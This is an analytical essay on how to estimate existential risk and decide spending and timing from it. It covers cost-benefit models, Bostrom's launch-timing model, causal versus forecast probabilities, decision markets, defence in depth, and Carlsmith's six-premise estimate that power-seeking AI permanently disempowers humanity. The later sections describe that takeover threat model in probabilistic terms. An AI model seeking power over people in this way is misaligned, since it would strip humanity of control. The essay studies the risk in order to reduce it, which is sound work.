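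In *Existential AI risk*, a published discussion of Jones's paper, Chevalier (2025) says the paper's core message, that society should be investing significantly to reduce the threat, "seems incontrovertible". She notes that Jones doesn't say who would do the spending, and considers a version in which each national government pays in proportion to its GDP. The message may well be right, but the 8% and the 15.8% are weak support for it. A better argument starts with what the cheapest measures would have to achieve.

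### What the first billions buy

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, make that argument with the kind of cost-benefit analysis that US agencies already use for road safety. They consider catastrophes that kill at least five billion people, and combine Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war into a risk of about 17% over a century, or 1.85% over a decade. They propose a package that includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, arms control, and research on AI safety. It would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, and they judge that it would lower the risk in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

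With a world population below nine billion, such a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine. Lowering its probability by 0.1 percentage points would therefore save about 181,500 of 330 million Americans on average. At $7 million per life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays at once and gets the whole benefit after ten years, discounted at 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion. The package still passes the cost-benefit test, even though the calculation excludes everyone outside the United States and gives no special weight to the long-run future. With their preferred estimate of a 0.5-percentage-point reduction and less cautious values for the other inputs, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

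On the cautious values, the package must lower the risk by about 0.06 percentage points to break even. Whether the risk for the decade is 1% or 5% doesn't much matter as long as the reduction stays the same, and Shulman and Thornley say that their risk estimates need not be accurate. This is consistent with Shulman's wish for credible values in the forum thread, where he was asking how to set budgets across causes rather than whether to fund one package.

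The weak point is the estimate that the measures would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points. To support it, Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a large number of worlds that fit the present evidence, and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar, but it would not be low on Jones's baseline assumptions. If $400 billion, about 1.4% of a year's US GDP, were all as effective as the first dollars in his model, it would lower the risk by about 0.005 points. That is a twentieth of the reduction Shulman and Thornley claim, and about a twelfth of what the package needs to break even. The two works cover different dangers, and Jones derives his rate by asking what a whole year's GDP could achieve, so it is a poor guide to what the best few billion could do. Still, the two works differ much more about how far spending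 would lower the risk than about how likely the danger is.

The evidence is better for pandemics. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have happened about once a century, so the yearly risk is around 1%. Even if no larger catastrophe were possible, cutting that risk to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the package's pandemic measures would cost.

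A package can pass a cost-benefit test, however, even if most of its money is badly spent. Of the roughly $320 billion that Shulman and Thornley itemise, about $300 billion is for pandemics and up to $10 billion is for AI. Suppose the AI work accounted for half of the 0.1-point reduction. The other half would be worth $323 billion, which is less than the remaining $390 billion of the budget, so that spending would be justified only if the benefit against smaller pandemics made up the difference. The total doesn't show whether the next billion should go to wastewater monitoring or to AI, though by Ord's figures AI accounts for more than half of the danger.

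Spending another billion on reducing a risk sometimes makes things worse. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad cites Ord's worry that technology for deflecting asteroids could also be used for mining or war, and might be more likely to send an asteroid towards the Earth than away from it. If so, a large asteroid risk would not be a reason to fund deflection research, though it could still be a reason to store food.

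A small programme needs to reduce risk only slightly to be worth its cost. On Shulman and Thornley's most cautious values, $1 billion is well spent if it lowers the probability of a catastrophe by about 1.5 in a million. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill, quoted in Thorstad's *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), suggest that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. Their figure is a judgement, but even if it were six times too high, the money would still be well spent. The US National Science Foundation's grants for AI safety, which Shulman and Thornley call a promising step, came to $20 million. Even with large errors in the estimates, there can be a case for spending many times that amount, but not for spending 8% of GDP.

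The same figure is a better reply to the worry about Pascal's mugging than a high P(doom) is, because that worry is about the chance of making a difference. People routinely wear seat belts against risks smaller than 1 in 100,000. But the figure has to be a *net* chance, so if a project might also cause the disaster, its supporters must subtract that probability before they compare the figure with anything else.

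### When the danger lasts

So far we have treated the loss from a catastrophe as a fixed number. But if most of the loss is the future that people would otherwise have had, its size depends on how dangerous that future is. Thorstad uses this to argue that pessimists about existential risk often have *less* reason to reduce it.

In his simplest model, which he takes from Ord, every century of human existence has the same value v and the same risk of extinction r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. The future is worth four centuries if r is 20%, because humanity probably won't last long, and 999 centuries if r is 0.1%.

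Now suppose an action removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later risks alone. Surviving this century is worth v/r, counting this century and everything after it. The action raises the chance of survival by f × r, so it is worth

f × r × v/r = f × v

The level of risk cancels out, so halving the risk is worth half a century of human life whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. Removing a fixed number of percentage points is therefore worth more when the risk is low. Taking off one point is worth a twentieth of a century if the risk is 20%, and half a century if it is 2%.

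If each century is worth more than the last, the future is more valuable, but pessimism about risk also does more to weaken the case for reducing it. If value grows linearly, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth half a century when r is 20% and five centuries when r is 2%. Even removing a tenth of the risk in *every* century would be worth only five ninths of a century in the basic model with r at 20%.

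The result changes if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is r for N centuries and then falls to a much lower level, after which the future is worth S. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk is then worth

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)<sup>N</sup>] + f × r × (1 − r)<sup>N−1</sup> × S

The first term is always small. The second can be very large because S can be, but it shrinks quickly as N grows. If the risk per century is 20% now and 0.1% later, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 16 centuries if the dangerous period lasts two centuries, 2.8 if it lasts ten, and 0.1 if it lasts fifty. Thorstad compares this with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. She should do all she can to stay safe if the danger will last only a weekend, but if it will last a year, she will almost certainly die anyway and might as well enjoy the days she has.

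The formula also shows when a higher estimate of the risk should make people do more. The second term is largest when r is 1/N. If the whole danger falls in a single century, as in the running example, the value of removing a given share of it always rises with r. If the danger lasts ten centuries, any increase in r above 10% lowers the value. Two people who both estimate r at 20% may therefore disagree about what to do if only one of them expects the danger to pass. Muñoz Morán, in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, extends the model to more complicated patterns of risk and to actions whose effects last for different lengths of time.

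Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass quickly, because the technologies that created it will keep improving. But he sets aside a major consideration for anyone whose main worry is AI, which is that advanced AI could itself end the dangerous period, for example by enabling one actor to manage all the other risks.

The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell replies that nobody needs to show that the danger is probably temporary, because even a 1% chance of enormous stakes makes the expected stakes enormous. His conclusion follows if the 1% is right. If the dangerous period lasts two centuries and the later risk is 0.01%, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 160 centuries. A 1% chance of that is worth 1.6 centuries, sixteen times the 0.1 that the constant-risk model gives. A 1 in 10,000 chance would add only 0.016 centuries.

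Thorstad answers that the 1% needs an argument. The optimistic version requires that risk is very high now, falls by a factor of perhaps 10,000 or more within a few centuries, and then stays low for a million years or longer. He sees no obvious reason to give that combination a probability of 1% rather than 1 in 100,000 or far less. Yetter-Chappell objects that his figure was only an illustration. He adds that the case for a temporary danger was described as inconclusive in the paper he was criticising, which is no reason to ignore it. He is right about the logic, but funders are still left needing another probability that nobody knows well. The dispute has little effect on Shulman and Thornley's calculation, because most of the benefit they count goes to people already alive, who will not be around for the later centuries.

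### How long to wait

For some decisions the scarce resource is time. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) asks when to launch an AI far more capable than people, if waiting makes the launch safer but people keep dying of old age and disease in the meantime. The model counts only the remaining years of people alive now. Before the launch their yearly death rate, m₀, is 1/40, so they would live another 40 years on average. If the launch succeeds, medical advances cut the rate to m₁ = 1/1,400. If it fails, everyone dies. The probability of failure starts at p₀ and falls at a continuous rate r as safety research proceeds, so after t years it is p₀e<sup>−rt</sup>.

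The expected number of years per person is

E(t) = (1 − e<sup>−m₀t</sup>)/m₀ + e<sup>−m₀t</sup> × (1 − p₀e<sup>−rt</sup>)/m₁

The first part is the years people live before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see it, times the chance that it goes well, times 1,400 years. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best time to launch:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If the expression in the square brackets is 1 or less, the best time is now.

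The condition is easier to understand when it is rearranged to show the risk at the moment of launch, which is (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). The initial risk p₀ has disappeared. It affects how long people have to wait, but the level of risk at which they should stop waiting depends only on the death rates and on the speed of safety progress. The table shows that level, followed by the waiting times Bostrom gives for three initial risks:

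| Fall in risk per year | Launch once risk is below | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | none | none | none |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 10 months | 12 months | 1.1 years |

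In the model, an early launch is best when safety progress is either very slow or very fast. If progress is very slow, a year of waiting reduces the risk only a little, and people die in the meantime. A short wait is enough if progress is very fast, because it removes nearly all the risk that waiting can remove. Long waits are best when the rate of progress is in between. Knowing only that the risk is 50% is therefore not enough to tell whether the best launch date is today or nine years from now.

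The recommendation is far less stable when progress is slow. With an initial risk of 50% that falls by 1% a year, the best choice in the basic model is to launch at once. If people discount future years at 3%, the best choice is to wait 29.1 years. If they also expect life after the launch to be twice as good, the best choice is again to launch at once. When the risk falls by half each year, the best wait is 3.9 years in the basic model, still 3.9 years with discounting, and 3.2 years with both changes. Bostrom describes the general pattern as robust, which is true when progress is fast.

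He then drops the assumption of steady progress. Researchers may learn most just after a system capable of superintelligence exists, when they can study and test it directly, and then run into diminishing returns. In that case the best plan is often to develop the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it fully. In a further version, nobody knows the initial risk, which could be anything from 1% to 99%, and safety tests give partial information about it. The best plan is then to launch early if the system keeps passing the tests and wait longer if it keeps failing, rather than to set a date in advance. A precise P(doom) at the start matters less under this plan, provided that whoever controls the launch will act on the tests.

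The model's results depend heavily on death rates because it counts only people who are alive now. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom objects that this leaves out future generations, who were central to Bostrom's earlier work. He adds that it misrepresents many living people, who care about what happens after them as well as how long they live. He thinks most people would refuse even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in exchange for living to 1,000. He also points out that Bostrom says nothing about consent, and argues that nobody should launch superintelligence without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

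Bostrom does state the restriction. The version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he posted on a forum opens with a warning that finding the best timing overall would require considering other important factors, and the paper says that its analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Haggstrom calls the restriction "a kind of deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom distance himself from the recommendations when critics challenge them. Haggstrom also dreads policymakers getting hold of the paper.

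A small change to the model can greatly change the best time to launch. Suppose that what matters is whether humanity survives to have a long future, and that dangers other than AI carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year. The loss from each year of waiting is then that 0.1% risk, instead of the 2.5% of people who die each year. With safety progress of 10% a year, the level of risk at which to launch falls from 19% to about 0.9%. If the risk starts at 50%, the best wait rises from 9.4 years to about 38.

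## Why comparing strategies needs a causal model

All the spending and timing models above include a figure for how far an action lowers the risk. Even an accurate forecast of the danger can't supply that figure. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, explain why with two decisions about rain. One policymaker sees clouds and must decide whether to take an umbrella to work, while another faces a drought and must decide whether to invest in a rain dance. The first only needs to know the chance of rain, but the second needs to know whether dancing causes rain.

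### Umbrellas and rain dances

Let X be the action, Y the outcome (here, rain) and π the payoff. The effect of doing slightly more of X is

dπ/dX = ∂π/∂X + (∂π/∂Y × ∂Y/∂X)

Kleinberg and colleagues label the first term "prediction" and the second "causation". The prediction term is what the action adds to the payoff when the outcome stays the same. An umbrella is useful in rain and a nuisance in sunshine, so its owner needs a forecast to know what it is worth. The causation term is how much the outcome matters, multiplied by how much the action changes it. This is zero for an umbrella, which has no effect on the weather. For the rain dance the prediction term is zero, because dancing is worth nothing unless it brings rain. (A real dance would cost money, but the cost is the same in any weather, so nobody needs a forecast to allow for it.)

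Their real example is hip and knee replacement. Recovery takes months, so the operation is futile for a patient who will soon die of something else. Using records from Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people, they predicted which patients would die between one and twelve months after surgery. About 4% of all patients died in that period, compared with 24% of the tenth of patients with the highest predicted risk. They left out deaths in the first month because the operation might have caused some of them, and including those deaths would have made the causation term relevant again.

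Most decisions about existential risk involve both terms. A refuge stocked with food is mostly an umbrella, because it doesn't make a nuclear war or a volcanic eruption less likely. Its value depends on how likely those catastrophes are and on which of them happens. *No Place to Hide?*, a review of how well different regions would withstand global catastrophes, found no place that is resilient to all of them, though Australia did well across the widest range. A treaty that restricts dangerous research is mostly a rain dance, because it is useless if it doesn't make a catastrophe less likely, however great the danger is.

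How we classify a decision depends on which outcome we consider. A refuge doesn't change the probability of nuclear war, but it is meant to lower the probability of extinction. Anyone who builds one needs to know whether the people inside would survive and could rebuild, which can't be learned from a forecast of nuclear war.

### When a forecast points the wrong way

The interventional probability of an outcome, written P(outcome | do(action)), is its probability if someone imposes an action. It differs from the ordinary conditional probability, P(outcome | action), when people's reasons for acting are connected with the outcome.

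Suppose a new technology has a 50% chance of being dangerous. The government has some evidence about this, so it pauses development with probability 80% if the technology is dangerous and 20% if it is not. A pause halves the risk in both cases:

| Chance of catastrophe | With a pause | Without a pause |
|---|---|---|
| If the technology is dangerous | 20% | 40% |
| If it is not | 1% | 2% |
| As an observer would find it | 16.2% | 9.6% |
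| If someone imposes the choice | 10.5% | 21% |

Of the technologies the government pauses, 80% are dangerous, so the observed risk with a pause is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 1% = 16.2%. Of those it leaves alone, 20% are dangerous, so the observed risk without a pause is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 2% = 9.6%. Pauses are followed by more catastrophes only because governments pause the more dangerous technologies, much as people who take medicine are more often ill than people who don't. Someone who compared only the two totals would wrongly conclude that pauses do harm.

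To find the effect of imposing a pause, one has to weight the two cases by how common they are overall:

P(catastrophe | do(pause)) = Σ P(catastrophe | pause, case) × P(case)

This gives 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 1% = 10.5%. The same calculation for imposing no pause gives 21%.

The formula is right only if the danger influences the decision to pause. Suppose instead that pauses drive research into secret laboratories, and that this raises the chance of a dangerous technology from 20% to 80%. An observer would find exactly the same figures, 16.2% and 9.6%, but now they would measure the effect of the pause, which really would do harm. No amount of data on pauses, dangers and catastrophes could distinguish these two stories if it didn't also show which came first or what else was going on. The causal model has to supply that. (For problems with many variables, people often draw the model as a Bayesian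 network, a diagram of what depends on what.)

Once the model is settled, some of the numbers can stay rough. In the original story, a pause halves the risk whatever the chance that the technology is dangerous, but the value of the pause depends on that chance. If a catastrophe means a loss of 1,000 units, a pause is worth 105 units when the chance of danger is 50%, and 29 units when it is 10%.

### P(doom) and what people will do

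Someone who knew every figure in the pause example would give a P(doom) of 12.9%, the average of 16.2% and 9.6%, because a pause is as likely as not. Her figure would rise to 21% if she became convinced that the government would never pause, and fall to 10.5% if she became convinced that it always would, though in either case she would have learned nothing about the technology. Her P(doom) therefore depends partly on her guess about whether the government will pause, which is the decision people want it to inform.

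Another person might also answer 12.9%, because he thinks the risk is 12.9% with or without a pause. He should oppose any pause that costs anything, while she should support any pause that costs less than 105 units.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn that AI could cause human extinction, dislikes the term "p(doom)" partly for this reason. In a thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, he objects that "you want action-conditional doom", and that people who give the same number may have wildly different models. He also complains that most people lack the training to express such a number meaningfully, and that it works socially like an astrological sign. He would rather ask people for the minimum policy they think is necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction.

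Several replies criticize his question. One asks whose policy he means, since a treaty, a US regulation and a rule inside AI companies differ greatly, and why a single policy should be enough. Another points out that every policy leaves some probability of extinction, and asks whether "prevent" means reducing it to 50%, 10%, 1% or zero. Without a chosen level, two people could name different policies while agreeing about what each would achieve. So the question needs probabilities too, although it does make people say what they think would work.

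Another commenter, who thinks about how to prevent an AI takeover, defends asking for its overall probability, but says the most useful numbers in practice are conditional on how hard AI systems turn out to be to control and on which strategy people follow. The post recommends at least distinguishing the risk of building superintelligence soon with present techniques from the overall risk. A reply objects that techniques will have changed by the time superintelligence is built, so the first figure could greatly overstate the danger.

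The objection to P(doom) is strongest when the person using it can change the policy. Someone deciding whether to save for retirement can do little about what governments will do, so she needs a forecast that allows for their likely behaviour, and P(doom) is such a forecast. A government deciding whether to pause instead needs two interventional probabilities, the probability of doom if it pauses and the probability if it doesn't.

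A forecast can also change what people do in a way that makes the forecast wrong. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example from Covid-19. Policymakers impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many infections is above 50%. Distancing always works, and without it there are always many infections. Few infections then follow a forecast above 50%, and many follow a forecast of 50% or less, so no forecast can be right.

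Their remedy is to make a separate forecast for each response, such as many infections without distancing and few with it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does something similar when it projects temperatures for different emissions scenarios. Separate forecasts remove the problem if the forecast affects the outcome only through the response, and nothing hidden affects both the response and the outcome. The second condition fails in the pause example, because the danger affects both.

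### Conditional forecasts and decision markets

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a way to collect such forecasts from many people, and called its use by governments futarchy. Traders in two markets buy contracts that pay $1 if, say, a war breaks out. Bets in one market are cancelled unless the government adopts a policy, and bets in the other are cancelled if it does. The two prices are supposed to show which choice is better.

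*Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, by the blogger Dynomight, argues that these prices are the wrong kind of probability. If markets on nuclear war were conditional on whether Donald Trump orders the US military to enforce a no-fly zone over Ukraine, traders would consider the risk that combat between US and Russian forces might escalate. They would also consider that a president who gives such an order is in a belligerent mood and may do other dangerous things. The difference between the prices would combine both considerations. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (Anders_H, 2015) had made the same point with an imaginary market in which Hillary Clinton's election and a nuclear attack on the United States were linked only because both depended on whether Kim Jong-un still ruled North Korea.

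Hanson, in *Decision Selection Bias*, agrees that this can happen but thinks it is rare. He argues that the conditional and causal estimates differ only when the decision-makers use information that the prices don't reflect. He would therefore let the market make the decision, or let the decision-makers trade in it, and announce clearly when the decision will come. Letting the market decide would work in the pause example. If traders knew that the decision would depend only on prices, a pause would no longer be a sign of danger, and catastrophe would trade at 10.5 cents with a pause and 21 cents without.

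Dynomight replies that putting the market in charge doesn't solve the problem, because other traders may still learn something before trading closes. Suppose coin A lands heads 60% of the time, while coin B has a 59% chance of being a trick coin that always lands heads and otherwise always lands tails. When trading closes, the organisers will flip whichever coin has the higher price, pay $1 per contract if it lands heads, and cancel the bets on the other. Coin A is the better bet for anyone who has to choose now, but a trader should pay more for B. If people discover before trading closes that B always lands heads, she will win, and if they discover that it always lands tails, its price will collapse and her bet will be cancelled, so she will get her money back.

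Bolton Bailey tried this with real traders, who knew they would learn the truth about coin B a day before the market closed. They bid B far above A. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts the result but attributes it to the order of events, in which traders set prices before new information arrives and somebody then decides. The prices were right by the time Bailey's market closed. If nobody knows when the decision will come, Hanson would hold a new market at each possible moment, with waiting as a third option. His reply is persuasive for decisions that an organisation can hand over to a market at a fixed time. A government acting on secret intelligence is unlikely to hand over its decisions this way, or to let its officials trade on what they know.

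A more general remedy is to make some decisions at random. In a comment on *No, futarchy doesn't have an EDT flaw*, Dynomight suggests rolling a 20-sided die and returning everyone's money unless it lands on 20, in which case the decision is made at random and the bets stand. Because a random decision doesn't depend on the danger, the price is then an interventional probability.

Hanson proposes a less disruptive version, in which a government randomly rejects 5% of the changes it would otherwise have adopted. A reader of his post asks whether the market would have to be conditional on the decision being random. In the pause example, it would. If the market covers every case without a pause, the random rejections raise the price of catastrophe only from 9.6 to 10.7 cents, and the pause still looks harmful. If it covers only the cases where a pause was rejected at random, the price is 32.4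 cents, because 80% of those technologies are dangerous. Comparing this with 16.2 cents for the pauses that went ahead shows that a pause halves the risk.

Even at 5%, randomising means that the government sometimes does what it believes is worse. If it decided on a pause, there would be a one in 20 chance that the pause didn't happen, which adds 0.8 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023) point out in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* that if the random choice is made rarer, payments to forecasters vary much more and whoever runs the market could lose a great deal. This is because a bet that counts only once in a hundred times has to pay a hundred times as much to give the same incentive.

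The method also works only if whoever makes the decision agrees to it. A commenter on *No, futarchy doesn't have an EDT flaw* gives the example of someone who wants to know what would happen if Apple sued them but can't make Apple roll a die first. Similarly, a government can't make a rival randomize its decision about whether to build a weapon. A market on human extinction also could not pay the traders who were right.

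Wang and Pfeiffer propose asking experts to forecast a proxy, something the decision-maker will observe whatever she chooses, so that she doesn't have to make decisions at random. For a new technology, the proxy might be the result of a safety test. The forecasts would help her judge whether the technology is dangerous, but she would still need a causal model to learn what a pause would achieve.

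### Three layers of defence

A causal model can be useful even if most of its numbers are rough. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divide the path to extinction into three stages, each with its own layer of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting. Response stops it from becoming global. Resilience means that some people survive a global catastrophe and eventually recover. If a terrorist group released an engineered virus, for instance, isolated communities and people with several years' food might outlast the pandemic. Extinction requires all three layers to fail:

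P(extinction) = P(it starts) × P(it becomes global | it starts) × P(it kills everyone | it is global)

If these probabilities are 10%, 20% and 1%, the risk is 0.02%. Halving any one of them halves the risk to 0.01%, and halving one would also halve the risk from any other starting values. A funder can therefore compare the layers without knowing how likely each is to fail, provided she knows what share of each probability her money would remove.

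Suppose that spending x units on any one of three layers divides that layer's probability of failure by 1 + x, so that each further unit achieves less. If a funder with six units puts them all into one layer, 1/7 of the original risk remains, or 14%. If she puts two into each layer, 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 of the risk remains, or 3.7%. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that splitting the budget between all three layers is usually best.

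That conclusion holds only if money is about equally effective in each layer. If it were only a fifth as effective at strengthening resilience, the funder should put three units each into prevention and response and nothing into resilience. The conclusion also assumes that work on one layer doesn't affect the others. Research on dangerous viruses might halve the chance that an outbreak becomes global, because vaccines would be ready sooner. But if it also doubled the chance of an outbreak by letting viruses escape, the risk of a global outbreak would stay the same.

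The probabilities also have to be multiplied separately for each danger. Suppose natural pandemics have probabilities of 20%, 10% and 0.1% at the three stages, and AI has 5%, 50% and 20%. Pandemics then contribute 0.002% to the risk of extinction, and AI contributes 0.5%. Halving the number of pandemics would prevent many more catastrophes than halving the number of AI catastrophes, but it would lower the total risk of extinction only from 0.502% to 0.501%.

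Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider only extinction, so their model leaves out some of what a funder may care about. Halving the chance that a catastrophe starts also saves people who would have died in catastrophes that fell short of extinction, while better resilience may save only the last survivors. Resilience also doesn't help against a future in which everyone stays alive but people have permanently lost control.

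Some conditions weaken all the layers at once. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call these risk factors, and give bad global governance as an example. Suppose each layer has a 10% chance of failing under good governance and a 50% chance under bad, and that the two are equally likely. Each layer's average chance of failure is 30%, and multiplying the three averages gives a risk of 2.7%. The true risk is 6.3%, because the layers tend to fail together. Halving the chance of bad governance would cut it to 3.2%, about the same reduction as halving one layer's failure rate.

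## How an explicit model of existential risk is built and updated

The three-layer defence model is simple, and the probabilities in the examples above are only illustrations. To model a real danger, a funder starts from the choice she has to make. She lists the ways the catastrophe could happen, works out which events depend on which, and estimates the probability of each event given the events before it. Then she combines the probabilities, checks which of them affect her choice, and revises them when new evidence arrives.

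### Choosing the question and listing the routes

The funder's decision determines what the model has to contain. Suppose the programme in the running example costs 10 units, so its threshold is 10%. To decide whether to fund it, the funder needs the total probability of the catastrophe that the programme would make less likely. To compare it with another programme, she also needs to know which events each would affect.

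A list of routes to catastrophe can be incomplete even if every entry is correct. A reader commenting on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* warns that defining "existential risk from misaligned AI" narrowly will produce a low figure for it, because some of the danger then counts as AI risk in general. Suppose AI that escapes control has a 5% chance of causing the catastrophe, and people who misuse AI have an independent 4% chance. The chance that at least one of them causes it is 1 − 0.95 × 0.96 = 8.8%, which is below the threshold. Including a forgotten third independent route with a 2% chance would raise the total to 10.6%, which is above the threshold, so the funder should pay for the programme if it works against all three.

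### Carlsmith's six premises

Every event along a single route has to happen, so the probabilities multiply. The best-known example for AI, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), estimates how likely it is that AI systems will permanently take power away from humanity by 2070. It covers systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion.

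He splits the question into six premises. Each probability assumes that all the premises above it are true:

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
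| Some systems in use do seek power this way, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The probabilities are Carlsmith's own judgements, and he gives reasons for them. For example, he gives a 35% chance that no trillion-dollar disaster happens because he expects smaller accidents to come first and people to react to them. A trillion dollars is only about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina, so he doesn't assume that a disaster on that scale would lead to humanity losing all power. But he thinks a world that had let such a disaster happen would be in serious trouble.

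Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for routes that don't quite fit the premises. When he raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in May 2022, he left the six probabilities in the report unchanged, so readers can't tell which part of the risk he now thought was greater. Knowing that would have been more useful than the new total to someone choosing between programmes.

He also did a sensitivity analysis. Low estimates for every premise gave a result of about 1%, and high estimates gave about 40%. Even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

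A funder whose threshold is 10% can test the model by raising the probability of one premise at a time to 100%. If she were certain that people will be able to build the systems, the total would rise only to 7.9%. Certainty about the incentives would raise it to 6.4%, certainty about the trillion-dollar disaster to 7.9%, and certainty that losing power would be an existential catastrophe to 5.4%. Only two premises could each raise the total past 10% on their own. One is that safe systems are much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones, and the other is that the damage grows until humanity has lost power. Either would have to rise from 40% to about 78%. If she can study only part of the argument, she should start with those two, though smaller increases in several premises could also raise the total past 10%.

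### What the reviewers' numbers did

Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Carlsmith worked, asked reviewers to assess the argument and give their own probabilities. Their estimates, which he collected in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, differ widely. Thorstad's figures multiply to 0.00002%. Nate Soares, who has long worked on AI alignment, writes in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that 5% is "much too low".

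Reviewers can also reach nearly the same total for different reasons. Ben Garfinkel's probabilities, in the order of the table, are 30%, 80%, 15%, 50%, 30% and 75%, which multiply to 0.4%. He disagrees with Carlsmith most about whether safe systems will be much harder to build, since he thinks developers may find it easy to select for AI that doesn't seek power. Another reviewer's probabilities are 25%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 20% and 50%, which multiply to 0.5%. This reviewer accepts Carlsmith's figure for the difficulty of building safe systems but expects the values of any AI that took over to be only slightly wrong, and perhaps better than ours. Convincing evidence that safe systems are very hard to build would therefore raise Garfinkel's total much more. Setting the premise about difficulty to 100% would multiply his total by nearly seven and the other reviewer's by two and a half.

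A group of 21 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, also answered the questions. Their median figures for the last three premises were 25%, 5% and 40%. These multiply to 0.5%, so the probability of all six premises could be at most 0.5%, even if the first three were certain. Yet the group's median for all six together was 1%. These figures can be consistent, because the median of a group's totals need not equal the product of its medians. But a model built from the separate medians would have given a lower risk than the group reported.

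### Do long chains make the risk look too small?

Eliezer Yudkowsky calls one mistake of this type the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone breaks an event into many stages, gives each a moderate probability, multiplies the probabilities, and concludes the event is very unlikely. Carlsmith discusses three ways his own argument might go wrong like this.

When people estimate the probability of a later premise, they may not fully imagine that the earlier ones have come true. This matters because premises can have a common cause, just as bad governance can make several layers of defence fail together. Suppose a forecaster thinks governments are equally likely to be competent or incompetent at handling AI. She considers two events: a trillion-dollar disaster, and the growth of that disaster until humanity loses power. She gives each a 20% chance if governments are competent and an 80% chance if they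 aren't. Each event looks 50% likely to her, so she multiplies the two and gets 25%. But once the disaster has happened, she should be 80% sure that governments are incompetent. The second event then has a 68% chance, and the probability of both is 34%.

People may also be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, which makes the overall probability depend on how many premises there are. Six premises at 70% each give 12%, and twelve at 70% give 1.4%. If the twelve came from splitting each of the six in two, their probabilities should average about 84%, which would keep the overall probability at 12%.

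Finally, the catastrophe may happen even if some of the premises are false. Somebody might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without a strong incentive, or use one that doesn't look attractive. Carlsmith accepts this and says his total is a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI.

He replies to the objection as a whole by saying that short arguments have a similar problem. Some events require many things to happen, and someone who estimates the probability in one go may not notice how many. He restates his argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again gets about 5%. This is weak evidence that the number of premises didn't distort his estimate, because he deliberately kept the two versions consistent.

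A chain of probabilities can just as easily make the risk look too large. Soares thinks it may be more natural to treat the catastrophe as something that any of many separate failures could cause. If six things all have to go right and each has an independent 90% chance, the chance that at least one goes wrong is 47%. That figure has the same weaknesses as Carlsmith's, because the six successes may depend on one another and humanity may survive one failure. If a modeller splits the question both ways and gets 5% one way and 47% the other, at least one set of probabilities is wrong. That is a reason to recheck the individual probabilities, but it doesn't support a total guessed without splitting the question.

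### Sampling the answers, and which average to use

In 2022 the Future Fund, a charitable foundation, offered prizes for arguments that would change its views on AI. It said it would change direction considerably if someone persuaded it that the risk was as low as 3%. One entry tried to "dissolve" the risk with a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had applied to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens if there should be many. They had shown that there can be a large chance that no alien civilisations exist even when the *average* estimate of their number is high.

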